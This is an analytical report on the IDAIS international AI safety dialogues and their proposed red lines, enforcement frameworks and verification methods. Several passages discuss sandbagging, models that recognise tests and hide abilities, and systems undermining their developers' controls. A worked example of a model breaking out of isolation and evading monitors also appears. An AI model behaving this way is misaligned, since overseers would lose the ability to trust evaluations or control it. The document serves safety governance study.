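Three of the red lines, on replication, cyberattacks and deception, concern what an AI system is "able to" do. The line on power seeking concerns the actions a system takes. The line on weapons concerns how a system affects what other people can do, which testers can measure in much the same way as the system's own abilities.

To test for an ability, evaluators give the system tools, time and repeated attempts. One success shows that the ability exists, but a failure is weaker evidence because a better prompt or tool might have brought success. Evaluators also often break a complex ability into parts, and must then decide how to interpret the partial results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute tested two models released in 2024 and early 2025 on tasks relevant to replication. Both did well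 at obtaining computing power, but their results on the other tasks were mixed. The Beijing statement has no rule for how many of these tasks a system must complete before it counts as able to replicate. Even a system that completed them all might still be unable to replicate, since it would have to carry out the steps in sequence, outside a laboratory and without being stopped.

Testing for a forbidden action poses a different difficulty, because evaluators need to know what the system will do in situations they have not created. Passing any number of tests does not prove that it will never cross the line. Users also search for prompts that get around a system's safeguards, so its behaviour in ordinary use is a poor guide to whether it will cross the line. Much of the work therefore has to continue after release, through monitoring.

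The choice also affects what a developer may build. A security company might want a system that can break into a client's network, with permission, to find its weaknesses. The World Economic Forum list would allow this because it prohibits only unauthorised access. The Beijing line might forbid it, because such a system could probably attack other networks without permission. Under an action line, the developer may keep a dangerous skill and add safeguards. The benefit depends on those safeguards holding, even after someone steals the model and tries to remove them.

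Later writers have often overlooked the distinction between actions and abilities. FAR.AI's account of the meeting lists power seeking among the things that prohibited systems "can" do, which turns the one line about actions into a line about abilities. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) makes the opposite change to the replication line, quoting it without the words "be able to" and "assistance". The World Economic Forum piece also treats replication as an action. A system that could copy itself but never had would comply with that version and violate the one that Russell had signed in Beijing a year earlier. A developer might therefore be able to keep such a system under supervision according to the later version, but have to abandon it under the signed one.

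### Why the other lines depend on the one about deception

A system that can mislead its testers makes every reassuring test result unreliable. Suppose testers think there is a 50 per cent chance that a new system can replicate itself. Their test detects this ability in 95 per cent of the systems that have it and never raises a false alarm. If the system does not replicate during the test, their estimate should fall to just under 5 per cent.

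Now suppose the system can recognise the test and hide its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. It will not replicate in the test whether or not it can, so the probability stays at 50 per cent. The same reasoning applies to tests for cyberattacks and help with weapons, and to a system that seeks power only when it believes nobody is watching. Only reassuring results lose their value in this way. A system that breaks into a test network is able to do so, even if it was trying to mislead the testers.

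The deception line is very difficult to test, because a system that testers sometimes catch has not deceived them consistently, and they would not detect one that always succeeds. Evidence therefore has to come from something other than the system's behaviour in ordinary tests. The Future Society recommends compulsory monitoring of the reasoning that models write out before they answer, but warns that current monitoring tools may not be good enough.

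Yi Zeng, who signed the Beijing red lines, later helped design a set of lines based on human oversight. *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, by Zeng, Guan and colleagues, describes the Beijing list as "somewhat ad hoc" and lacking a supporting theory. They divide an AI disaster into a trigger, a system failure and an escalation, and derive four lines from ways of interrupting that sequence. The first is that AI must not be able to bypass or mislead human oversight, which they think makes the other lines enforceable. It includes the Beijing line on deception and part of the one on power seeking.

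Their remaining lines cover actions aimed at whole populations without consent, changes to the rules that govern infrastructure, and independent research on technologies that do not benefit humanity. The scheme gives clearer reasons for each line than the Beijing statement does, but it is no easier to apply. Zeng and his co-authors acknowledge that "critical decisions", which humans are supposed to control, still needs a definition. It is even harder to judge whether a technology benefits humanity than whether a system has gained power unduly.

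### How the signatories wanted to keep the lines

The second half of the statement sets out measures under three headings. On governance, the signatories wanted countries to immediately register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability, so that governments could see the most advanced systems within their borders and stop dangerous ones from spreading. National regulators would adopt requirements in line with a global standard. Countries would need to pass an international audit of their regulations to have access to global markets, and multilateral institutions would have enforcement powers.

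Registering training runs matters because it would also cover systems that a company never releases. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in 2025, and 17 of them expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use.

The signatories asked for evaluation methods that would turn the lines into usable tests. They wanted investment in red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and in automated evaluation under human oversight. Developers would have to show that their systems will not cross the lines, through experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. According to the post on the OECD site, developers of many current language models "probably" could not meet this standard, because nobody can trace a model's decisions well enough and because the models learn by imitating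 people, who do not always behave safely.

The section on technical cooperation proposes visiting researcher programmes, conferences and workshops, and repeats the Ditchley demand that developers and government funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Later that month HongJiang Zhang, who signed both statements, publicly argued for a much lower minimum of 10 or 15 per cent, according to AI Safety in China.

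The signatories did not specify who would decide that a system had crossed a line. The international auditors would examine countries' regulations, not AI systems, and the statement names no body to judge the developers' evidence. The signatories also did not specify what should happen after a violation. The statement omits the earlier Ditchley statement's instruction that operators immediately shut down the system and all its copies. Only later meetings discussed enforcement in more detail.

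Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, addressed some of the gaps at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. In remarks published by Concordia AI, he called for an international network to test continuously for early warning signs, and for agreed protocols that would take effect when a system crossed a threshold. Developers might then have to do more safety research and accept more human oversight until they had proved the system safe.

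### The sentence about the Cold War

In their opening paragraph, the signatories credited "international scientific and governmental coordination" with having "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" during the Cold War, and said humanity needed to coordinate again. They did not name Pugwash or any specific treaty or crisis.

The English sentence could refer to scientists coordinating with each other and governments doing the same. The Chinese version that IDAIS published is easier to read as cooperation between scientists and governments, which is closer to what admirers of Pugwash claim. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* reported the sentence as a comparison with "bilateral efforts", which leaves out the scientists.

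Even the cautious phrase "helped avert" goes beyond the evidence. Nobody can know how the Cold War would have gone without the scientists' meetings, and historians have not been able to establish whether Pugwash changed government decisions, even in the well-documented case of the test ban. The treaties of 1963 and 1972 may have made relations safer, but that does not show that they averted a war. Fear of retaliation and luck are obvious alternative explanations for the absence of nuclear war.

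The Chinese and Western scientists were also citing a history that mainly involved the United States and the Soviet Union, and in which China had barely participated. If loss of control over AI would harm every country, rivals have a reason to coordinate whether or not scientists helped to prevent a war sixty years ago, so the argument for red lines does not depend on that history.

### Setting limits before the danger exists

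In Beijing, the signatories tried to limit what AI may do before anyone had built the systems they feared. The Pugwash scientists mostly discussed weapons that governments already had. When they met in 1957, the hydrogen bomb was several years old, and they could estimate the damage from fallout using data from real explosions. The later arms agreements limited things that a government could observe or count, such as atmospheric tests and missile defence sites.

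Missile defence is the nearest Pugwash example, because scientists argued for limits in 1964, well before either country had a large system in place. The 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA is closer still, since its participants also discussed hazards that had not yet caused a disaster. Acting early is politically easier because nobody has to give up a weapon or a profitable product, but it leaves scientists without a known object to measure. The sealed seismic stations of 1962 could record tremors, whereas a new ability inside an AI system produces no comparable signal that another country could detect from outside.

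The case for agreeing on such vague lines depends partly on how long precise ones would have taken. Tse invoked the precautionary principle to defend early agreement, because the stakes are high and progress could be very rapid. Some harms would also be irreversible, so punishing a developer afterwards would be useless. Nuclear power regulators already set a required level of safety first, and an operator who does not know how to reach it may not run the plant. On this view, the definitions can improve later. Regulators could first agree on cases that are clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable, then use worked examples to narrow the grey area between them.

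Rivals can also agree on a short list of extreme dangers. In an interview the week after the meeting, Xue Lan, a signatory who directs an institute for international AI governance at Tsinghua University, proposed that international rules focus on "bottom lines" because countries have obvious common interests there, such as avoiding loss of control. He compared such rules with the global rules on civil aviation safety and thought national governments might handle the ordinary risks of AI themselves.

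The main objection is that a vague line restrains nobody. Each developer can decide that its own system has not increased its power "unduly" or helped anyone "substantially", and a rival government has no agreed measure for disputing that judgment. The World Economic Forum piece makes clarity the first property of a good red line, and all five Beijing lines fall short of it. Many participants in the London session also warned that red lines could become purely symbolic without technical means to verify compliance. Vague wording may also hide disagreement if signatories expect different things from the same sentence.

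Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers who build AI systems, and defined a red line for them as a limit that should trigger a major response from developers or governments. The interviewees were divided over whether regulators should set such limits, although 20 of them considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. Almost all favoured measures to make companies more transparent. The sample is small, and only about one in seven of the researchers invited took part, so opinion may differ among AI researchers as a whole. But the interviews suggest that researchers who fear a danger do not necessarily support a red line against it.

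Vague lines are therefore defensible only for a limited time. The lines gave Chinese and Western scientists a shared list that specialists could refine while doing so would still have burdened developers little. If companies reach the disputed abilities before the lines are refined, every proposed definition will permit or prohibit an existing product. The signatories seem to have understood this, as they asked for working tests before there was "a meaningful risk" of any system crossing the lines.

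## Plans to enforce the red lines, from Venice 2024 to Shanghai 2025

IDAIS held its third meeting six months after Beijing, from 5 to 8 September 2024, at the Casa dei Tre Oci in Venice. The Berggruen Institute hosted it with the Safe AI Forum. According to FAR.AI's account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the subject was how to enforce the Beijing red lines. The scientists first discussed early-warning thresholds, international institutions and verification, which means ways for one party to check that another is keeping a rule without relying on trust. They turned the discussions into a statement and presented it to a group of policymakers, including the former Irish president Mary Robinson, who also signed it.

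The result was IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). Economists call something a public good if people can benefit from it without paying and one person's benefit leaves no less for others. Everyone then has a reason to let others pay, so the world ends up with too little of it. The signatories used the term because the risks are global. They did not discuss the economics, but it helps explain why they wanted many governments to fund research together. They also asked states to "carve out AI safety as a cooperative area", separate from their competition over capabilities. That separation is hard to keep because a technique that makes a model more reliable often makes it more useful too.

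### The three Venice proposals

The signatories wanted emergency preparedness agreements and institutions because they did not know when dangerous systems would arrive. Each country would set up an authority to detect and respond to AI incidents on its own territory. An international body would bring these authorities together and make sure that every state adopted a minimum set of measures, including model registration, disclosure and tripwires. The signatories did not define a tripwire, but the word usually means a signal, agreed in advance, that triggers a planned response. The national authorities would also report incidents and draw up a global contingency plan.

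The safety assurance framework, the most detailed of the proposals, would require developers to show their national authority that their systems will not cross red lines such as those from Beijing.

The signatories also called for independent research on safety and verification, supported by a series of global funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development. The Ditchley and Beijing statements had asked developers to spend a third of their own research budgets on safety, but the Venice signatories gave no figure. In their summary, they wanted governments and philanthropists to fund the research so that it would be independent. In the detailed section they added corporations, without explaining how researchers would stay independent of the companies whose claims they were checking.

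The signatories meant these measures only as a start. In the longer term, they wanted an international regime to prevent anyone from developing models that could cause a global catastrophe, but they did not describe how it would work.

### How the framework would treat one model

If a company in country A plans to train a model, M, that it expects to write and run software for days without help, it has to worry about at least two of the Beijing red lines, those on replication and cyberattacks.

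It would begin by registering M. The Venice signatories mention "declarations of significant training runs" but do not say how large a run must be to count as significant. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) collects thresholds from laws and treaty proposals. Most are in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to train the model. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶. Proposals for international agreements mostly set lower limits, and the lowest is 10²¹, which is 100,000 times smaller than the American threshold.

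The company would then test M against early-warning thresholds, which the signatories define as levels of capability indicating that a model "may cross or come close to crossing a red line". The signatories set no thresholds and did not say who should, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a system needs six skills to copy itself onto outside computers, and that regulators have put the threshold at four. A model with three of the skills would need only limited testing, but M has five, so it would face much stricter requirements.

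This kind of threshold makes good use of imperfect tests. Scholefield and colleagues report the researcher Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, answering questions about biology is much easier than helping a beginner make a biological weapon. Under the Venice framework, M's high score would lead to closer examination rather than an automatic ban. The threshold works poorly for models that hide their abilities, since they would score below it and receive the lightest testing.

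Because M is above the threshold, the company has to submit a safety case. The signatories describe a safety case as a quantitative analysis, like those engineers already provide in other safety-critical fields, that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. For sufficiently advanced systems, it should also cover the company's incentives and lines of accountability.

The company might argue that M could copy itself only by getting past three barriers in the same year. It might put the chance that M breaks out of its isolated computing environment at 1 in 100, evades the monitoring software at 1 in 20, and finds outside computers to run on at 1 in 10. Multiplying these gives 1 in 20,000, but this is valid only if the three failures are independent, and a model skilled enough to break out may also be good at evading monitors. If the failures tend to occur together, the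 true figure could be as high as 1 in 100. Reviewers would have to decide which figure to believe and whether it was low enough, but the signatories named no acceptable level of risk.

Tests alone cannot supply such figures. The signatories wrote that testing gives only "a coarse-grained understanding of a model". One reason is statistical. If testers see no failures in n independent trials, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that M misbehaves in fewer than one task in a million, they would need about three million tasks without a failure. Even then, the result would hold only if the tasks resembled real use and M behaved the same way outside the tests. Scholefield and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

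The signatories said states should require independent auditors to check the company's claims before release, with enough access to its staff, systems and records to do so. They only suggested that states could also require independent experts to approve the safety case for models above the threshold before any further training or deployment, which would let those experts stop M. The signatories did not say who would choose and pay the auditors, how the experts would settle a disagreement, or what country A's authority should do if the company failed to convince it.

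The signatories also did not make clear when the safety case is due. In the summary of their proposals, they asked for it before a company deploys a model. In the detailed section, the framework covers systems that companies "develop or deploy", and the experts might have to give their approval before training continues. If the safety case is due only at deployment, the company could use M privately for months to help build its successor without having to show a safety case to anyone outside.

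After release, the company or the authorities would automatically monitor M's behaviour, record incidents in a central database and track its use in critical systems. The signatories wanted this because models will increasingly interact with users and other AI systems in combinations that nobody can test beforehand. They also proposed automated checks that the assumptions in the safety case still hold. If the company had assumed that M would handle only office work and a customer connected it to the controls of a water plant, the software should detect this and safely shut M down. This works while M runs on computers that the company controls. If the company published M's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone could run a copy without the checks. The Ditchley signatories had wanted registration to cover open-source copies, but the Venice statement has no provision for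 them.

Country B might accept country A's assessment of M. The signatories hoped that states would make their national frameworks comparable and recognise each other's results. If B did not trust A, it would need to check that M got the scores the company reported and that the safeguards in the safety case were in place. Later it might also want to check whether A was declaring its own large training runs. The signatories listed three kinds of method for this: independent audits, software such as audit trails, and mechanisms built into AI chips. They presented these as subjects for research, so in 2024 B would have had to take much of what A told it on trust.

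### Market access as a penalty

The signatories suggested that states could enforce the rules on each other by "conditioning access to markets on compliance with global standards". The Beijing statement contained a similar idea, under which a country would have to pass an international audit of its regulations before its companies could sell abroad.

If a country refuses to adopt the framework, other countries stop its companies from selling AI services to their citizens. Those companies lose foreign customers and so have a reason to press their own government to change course. The method is attractive because no inspector has to enter the country that refused, and because governments already have the power to regulate what companies sell in their markets.

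The threat works only on developers who want to sell abroad. A company that gets 40 per cent of its revenue from foreign customers would probably accept safety rules that cost it 5 per cent. A military laboratory has no foreign sales to lose, and a company that keeps its best model for internal research may not care much about losing them. The countries applying the penalty must also make up a large share of the world market, which would be difficult if the United States and China were on opposite sides.

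They would also have to agree that A had broken the rules, and each side has reasons to distrust the other's judgment. Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University, argues in the opinion article *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) that American terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" have become "tools of industrial policy" that protect certain companies and control market access. Dong uses the example of Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic at first offered only to selected institutions. Dong believes that access followed geopolitical camps more closely than safety records, but the article doesn't compare safety records to support this. Even if the suspicion is wrong about Mythos, it matters for the Venice proposal, which would make exclusion from a market an official penalty. A Chinese company that lost its European customers because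 of a report by Western auditors would have an obvious reason to call the report protectionist. Rivals therefore need a way of checking violations that both accept before market access can serve as a penalty between them.

### Shanghai and the evidence of deception

The fourth meeting, held in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, ended the day before the World AI Conference opened there. The Safe AI Forum organised it with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Andrew Yao heads, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The discussion was narrower than in Venice and focused on deception by AI systems and the possibility of their escaping human control. As in Beijing, the participants afterwards presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives.

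The signatories in Venice had mostly written about systems that did not exist yet, but in Shanghai they wrote that some current systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) treats this sentence as the main change from earlier statements and as a sign of greater urgency. The wording is clearly different, though Concordia AI is not a neutral observer, since its chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the statement.

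"Propensity" is a stronger claim than "capability" because it means that a system sometimes deceives unasked, not just that it can deceive when asked. According to IDAIS, the signatories supported the claim with several examples and case studies. In a typical experiment of this kind, researchers put a model in a situation where its task conflicts with its developers' controls, and record whether it misleads them or tries to get around the controls. Because the researchers design the situation to provoke such behaviour, the results show that it can happen but not how often it happens in ordinary use. The results are still a serious problem for the Venice framework, which uses tests to decide which models need a safety case.

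The first of the signatories' three demands was that developers give safety assurance through rigorous evaluations, red teaming and monitoring before and after release. This is close to what the Venice signatories had wanted.

They also called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. These lines would cover actions that AI systems must never take, whereas three of the five Beijing lines prohibit abilities. Actions are easier to check in one respect, because they can leave traces in a computer's records, while an unused ability leaves none. For example, inspectors could search network records for signs that a system had copied itself to an outside computer without permission. But they may find those signs only after the harm is done. Outside IDAIS, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* also asks governments for "clear and verifiable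 red lines".

The remaining demand was for research into systems that are safe by design, where developers build safety in from the beginning. At present they usually train a powerful general model and then add safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the first two IDAIS statements, told a forum held by Concordia AI that existing safety methods break easily under deliberate attack. She wanted systems with provable guarantees.

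Researchers can already provide guarantees of this sort for some computer programs. In formal verification, they specify exactly what a program must or must not do, such as never changing files outside one folder, and then prove mathematically that it complies. A Shanghai AI Laboratory project applies this method to code written by AI systems. But a proof about the code does not cover the model that wrote it. To prove that a model will never deceive its designers, researchers would first have to define deception precisely enough for a proof. Safe-by-design research could eventually reduce the need for outside checks, but governments could not rely on it for an agreement in the near future.

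The laboratory did more to fill a gap left by Venice. At the conference after the Shanghai meeting, it released a risk management framework, written with Concordia AI, with both red lines and early-warning indicators. These cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication and collusion between systems. In a separate technical report, researchers tested 18 leading models against them. IDAIS deserves little credit for the idea, because the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had already proposed yellow warning lines and red lines at the 2024 conference, two months before the Venice meeting.

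### What could replace the seismic signal

An underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground whether or not the testing government cooperates, so the sealed stations proposed at Pugwash in 1962 would only have improved recordings of an existing signal. A finished AI model is a file and produces no such signal.

The nearest physical equivalent is the computing power that developers need for training. Scholefield and colleagues quote a description of it as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", because it depends on specialised chips that only a few companies supply. If a data centre runs 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40 per cent of full speed for 30 days, they perform about 10²⁵ operations, which is the European threshold. An inspector who knows how many chips there are and how long they ran can therefore estimate the largest model the developer could have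 trained, without seeing the model.

The estimate becomes less useful over time. An explosion of a given size in a given kind of rock produces much the same tremor every year, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that took 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would take an eighth of that in 2027. Some researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues would therefore revise the thresholds every couple of months. Experts also disagree about whether to count computing used after the main training, either to improve the model or to run it.

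Computing power is also a poor measure of danger. Seismologists who had to distinguish explosions from earthquakes could look for differences in the recordings, but a training run for a harmless scientific model and one for a model that could attack power stations might use the same chips for the same number of days. Counting chips can show another country where to look, but not whether a system has crossed any of the Beijing red lines.

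For that, inspectors would need records from inside the data centre. Dong proposes tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. A common method gives each entry a short digital fingerprint calculated from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone later changes an entry, the fingerprints no longer match, so an inspector who holds a copy of the latest one can detect the change without having read the log beforehand. Such records are the closest counterpart to the sealed recorders of 1962, since neither government would have to trust the other not to alter the log.

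However, a log covers only the computers that keep one. The company could run M honestly on its declared machines and secretly run a more dangerous model elsewhere. Logs would not reveal an undeclared data centre in the way that ground tremors can reveal an undeclared underground nuclear test. Inspectors could compare the logs with the number of chips at a site. If there were 10,000 chips but the logs accounted for the work of only 8,000, they would ask about the rest. They would still need to find every large site first. Mechanisms on the chips, which the Venice signatories suggested studying, might help by recording activity wherever the chips are.

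Developers will also refuse inspections that expose their trade secrets. Dong writes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. In principle, a company could use this to prove that a model received a certain score on an agreed test while keeping the model secret. Dong does not discuss how much such proofs would cost for the largest models, and says verifiable safety is at an early stage, with benchmarks, tools and rules still unsettled.

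Even a perfect proof of the score would not solve the problem raised in Shanghai, that a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it. In the test-ban talks, each government worried that the other would cheat. With AI, a company and its government could both be honest and still report a false result. Dong acknowledges this and concludes that verification must be independent and continuous rather than a one-off certificate, and that rivals must design it together.

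The Safe AI Forum has made verification a regular subject of the dialogues. Its researcher Saad Siddiqui, who signed the Venice and Shanghai statements, gave his personal views in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Interview with Saad Siddiqui* (2026). He thinks any future US-China agreement on advanced AI will depend on verification, because the two countries trust each other so little. He compares verifying such an agreement with nuclear arms control and with Open Skies, under which countries let each other fly unarmed observation aircraft over their territory. He also considers verification one of the few technical subjects on which the two rivals could cooperate at fairly low risk.

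That last judgment depends on what they share. An inspector who learns enough about M to check its safety case may also learn how to build it, and Guest and colleagues had warned organisers about this kind of leak. Siddiqui's practical suggestion, which carries less risk, is for AI institutes and national laboratories in different countries, including China, Singapore and Britain, to run joint tests and develop a common vocabulary for the dangers. Specialists would then find out whether they interpret the same results in the same way. In 1959, American and Soviet scientists interpreted seismic data differently after their governments had already begun to negotiate.

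Dong cites Cold War arms control as a precedent and argues that rivals can build the technical methods before they trust each other. The Venice signatories wrote more generally that trusted verification methods had allowed states to commit to agreements despite geopolitical tensions. The test ban only partly supports this hope, because the proposal for sealed recorders did not end the dispute over inspections, and the 1963 treaty banned only the tests that each side could detect from outside.

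An AI agreement on the same principle would begin with large data centres and training runs, which other countries have some chance of detecting. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a more ambitious treaty, under which an international network of AI safety institutes would audit models above a computing threshold and could pause their development if the risks were unacceptable. The auditors would have to work inside the companies, so governments would again have to negotiate access, which they failed to agree on in 1963.

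## The London meeting of 2026 and attacks by non-state actors

The fifth IDAIS meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. The Safe AI Forum organised it with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and all four scientists who convened the first meeting attended. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a notice from the institute Ya-Qin Zhang founded, has the full statement in Chinese and English. The signatories in Shanghai had warned that AI systems might deceive their developers, but in London they wrote about people who use AI to attack others, particularly non-state actors, who act without a government's authority and range from terrorist organisations to lone individuals.

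### More attackers and worse attacks

The signatories said AI is "lowering the floor for who can cause harm", because an untrained person can ask a model to do work that once took specialists weeks. They said it also increases the harm an attacker can do, for example by hitting thousands of targets at once or shutting down a power grid. Wider access alone would let more people commit small crimes, and if AI only made attacks more damaging, governments could concentrate on the few groups with the skill to exploit it. The two effects together let many more people attempt the worst attacks, and no police force can watch them all.

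The signatories thought this had gone furthest in cyberattacks. They wrote that frontier systems already took hours to finish coding work that would take expert teams weeks, and could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser.

They expected biological threats to develop more slowly than cyberattacks. Within two years, they wrote, frontier systems had gone from well below PhD-level experts to above them on open-ended questions, protocol writing and laboratory troubleshooting. Controlled studies had found that AI gave substantial help with virology protocols compared with the internet alone, but by mid-2025 it could help non-experts with only some steps of the physical work. The difference in pace is probably because growing a pathogen takes materials, equipment and practice, while a cyberattack needs little more than a computer. The signatories also noted that models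 trained on genomes had already generated viable new organisms.

Three of them, Andrew Yao, Yi Zeng and Brian Tse, had already signed the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, which deals with AI and the life sciences.

### The forecast for April 2027

The statement's boldest claim is that non-state actors "with minimal capacity" will gain "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities" within a year. The signatories added that some damage was now likely because preparation had lagged, but that urgent action could still prevent harm to society as a whole.

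The forecast period ends in April 2027, but people may still disagree about whether the forecast came true. "State-level" could mean the abilities of the American intelligence services or those of a small country. "Certain" capabilities might be only two or three. Gaining access could mean that a capable model is on sale, or that somebody has used one in an attack. On the weakest reading, the forecast was almost true when the participants signed it, since the same text says that anyone with access to some frontier systems can already carry out specialist operations.

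It was still a large change from earlier expert opinion. In a discussion published by the Atlantic Council, Aaron Brantly of Virginia Tech had said that non-state armed groups posed no significant cyber threat to the United States and its allies. He knew of very few groups without state backing that could find and exploit vulnerabilities to substantial effect.

Test results give some support to the signatories' forecast. National AI safety institutes measure the length of the cyber tasks that a model can complete without human help. According to the Paris Peace Forum (2026), this length was doubling every 4.7 months in early 2026, compared with an estimate of every eight months in late 2025. At the earlier rate, tasks would get almost three times longer in a year, and at the newer rate almost six times. But the forecast was partly based on these figures, so they cannot confirm it. They also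 describe the best models, which attackers may not be able to get.

In May, Google's Threat Intelligence Group published details of an AI-enabled cyberattack it had discovered, according to the biodefence newsletter *Five Things* (2026). Anadolu Agency's *AI could become a powerful weapon for criminals and rogue states* reported that in June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that models capable of enabling highly sophisticated attacks could emerge within months. The warning agrees with the London forecast that the threat is growing, but it implies that the agencies thought such models did not yet exist, whereas the London signatories thought some already did. Later in the summer, more than 100 signatories of an open letter warned that there was little time to prepare, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic,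 tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026). The letter and the Five Eyes warning are both expert opinion and provide little evidence of what attackers have done.

The strongest evidence that AI models can carry out cyberattacks came from the AI companies themselves, whose models broke into outside organisations in 2026. *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (Karadeglija, 2026) lists cases from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. However, these companies have far more computing power than a criminal gang, so the incidents do not show who else could use the models this way. None of these reports describes a group with few resources using AI to shut down a hospital or a power grid. The forecast looks well founded about what the models can do, but whether such groups could carry out these attacks with them is unproven.

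### Testing, delay and access

The most concrete recommendations on cyberattacks are about how developers release their models, which largely determines who has access to them. Governments and developers would jointly set thresholds of cyber capability. A model above a threshold would be tested before deployment, and its developer would delay wider release if the results warranted it. During the delay, trusted defenders would get early access so they could find and repair weaknesses. After release, the developer would restrict access to the most dangerous models with measures such as identity checks, and monitor use for signs of an attack while protecting users' privacy.

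Suppose a new model can find hundreds of flaws in the software that hospitals use. The software's makers need 60 days to repair them, and the hospitals need another 90 to install the repairs. If the developer releases the model to everyone at once, attackers have up to 150 days to exploit the flaws. If the developer gives it only to defenders for the first 150 days, hospitals can install the repairs before attackers get the model, except on the old machines that many hospitals run and nobody updates. The signatories therefore wanted public money to replace legacy systems and to rewrite old code in memory-safe languages, which stop a program from reading or writing memory it should not access.

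The delay is useful only while no comparable model is available. If a competitor is 120 days behind and publishes its model immediately, attackers have a month to exploit the unrepaired systems. A company that waits also loses sales to one that doesn't. This is the best argument for the signatories' demand that governments set the thresholds in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". The signatories did not say whether they meant a treaty, national laws or contracts between a government and its developers, and the Chinese term is no clearer.

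Governments can interrupt a release without a compact. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline after a US government directive about cybersecurity, and access later resumed, according to Hindustan Times' *Innovation exists everywhere, opportunity does not*. But the government acted after the models were in use, whereas the London signatories wanted release to depend on prior testing.

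The London participants also wanted the leading AI countries, above all the United States and China, to build "domestic capacity" to evaluate models for dangerous abilities. The Chinese version uses a word that can also mean "self-reliant". Under this plan each government relies on its own testers, which avoids the argument over foreign inspectors that stalled the test-ban talks. But national testers can examine a foreign model before its release only if the developer gives them access. The Venice statement had called for independent audits and for countries to recognise each other's results, but the participants in London dropped both proposals.

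Several recommendations would still require rivals to work together. Governments would share signs of AI-enabled attacks across borders, and developers would cooperate with the police and with bodies such as Interpol. Kyle Chan takes part in a separate Track II dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, he argues that purely national rules would be weak because non-state actors would practise "safety arbitrage", choosing whichever country's models had the fewest restrictions. He also proposes that the US and Chinese governments agree common rules on what models may output, and set up emergency channels in case an attacker disguised an attack on one country as the work of the other.

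### Biology and openly released models

Identity checks and monitoring fail once a developer publishes a model's weights, and so would the automatic checks proposed in Venice. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted by China Daily, says that such models have safeguards that are easier to remove and that the models cannot be recalled. To address cyberattacks, the London signatories proposed testing such releases with particular care and delaying them where necessary, because they are irreversible.

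For biology, the signatories also suggested that developers research and introduce ways to filter the most dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. This is more robust than training a model to refuse, because an attacker who removes a filtered model's refusals gets less of this knowledge. However, someone with the missing data can put it back by training the model further. The signatories therefore asked governments to help secure the most worrying pathogen datasets, and said that filtering would only slow the spread of dangerous knowledge while developers worked on stronger protection. They did not propose filtering for cyberattacks, presumably because a model that writes good software needs much of the knowledge that an attacker needs.

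The recommendations on open models would place a heavy burden on Chinese companies. In September 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* ran an article on whether it was safe for China to open-source its best models. Chinese signatories were supporting limits on a practice important to their own industry, which makes their support more credible than if the burden had fallen only on American firms. In September and October the newsletter also covered a staged release of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 and limits on cyber offence in another, Kimi. Both measures resemble the signatories' recommendations, but commercial or official pressure could explain them equally well.

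Screening DNA synthesis orders is a safeguard outside the AI system. A person who designs a pathogen on a computer still has to obtain the genetic material, often from a company that makes it to order. The company can compare each order with sequences from known dangerous organisms and refuse or investigate a match. The signatories wanted countries to make screening comprehensive and mandatory as "an immediate priority", because a determined buyer needs only one supplier that does not screen. However, screening against a list of known pathogens may miss a new design, and the signatories feared designs "more dangerous than anything found in nature".

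Under the other biological recommendations, countries would set up tiered oversight, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, and give the authorities early access to models that might greatly help an attacker. Until better defences exist, only approved users, such as researchers at vetted institutions, would have access to the most dangerous abilities and datasets. Governments would also invest in detecting and containing outbreaks, especially in regions where biosecurity is weak.

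### Where the two language versions disagree

Near the end of the English text, the signatories warn that "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake. The Chinese version gives a smaller sum, hundreds of billions of dollars, but more lives, tens of millions, so the two versions could not come from the same estimate.

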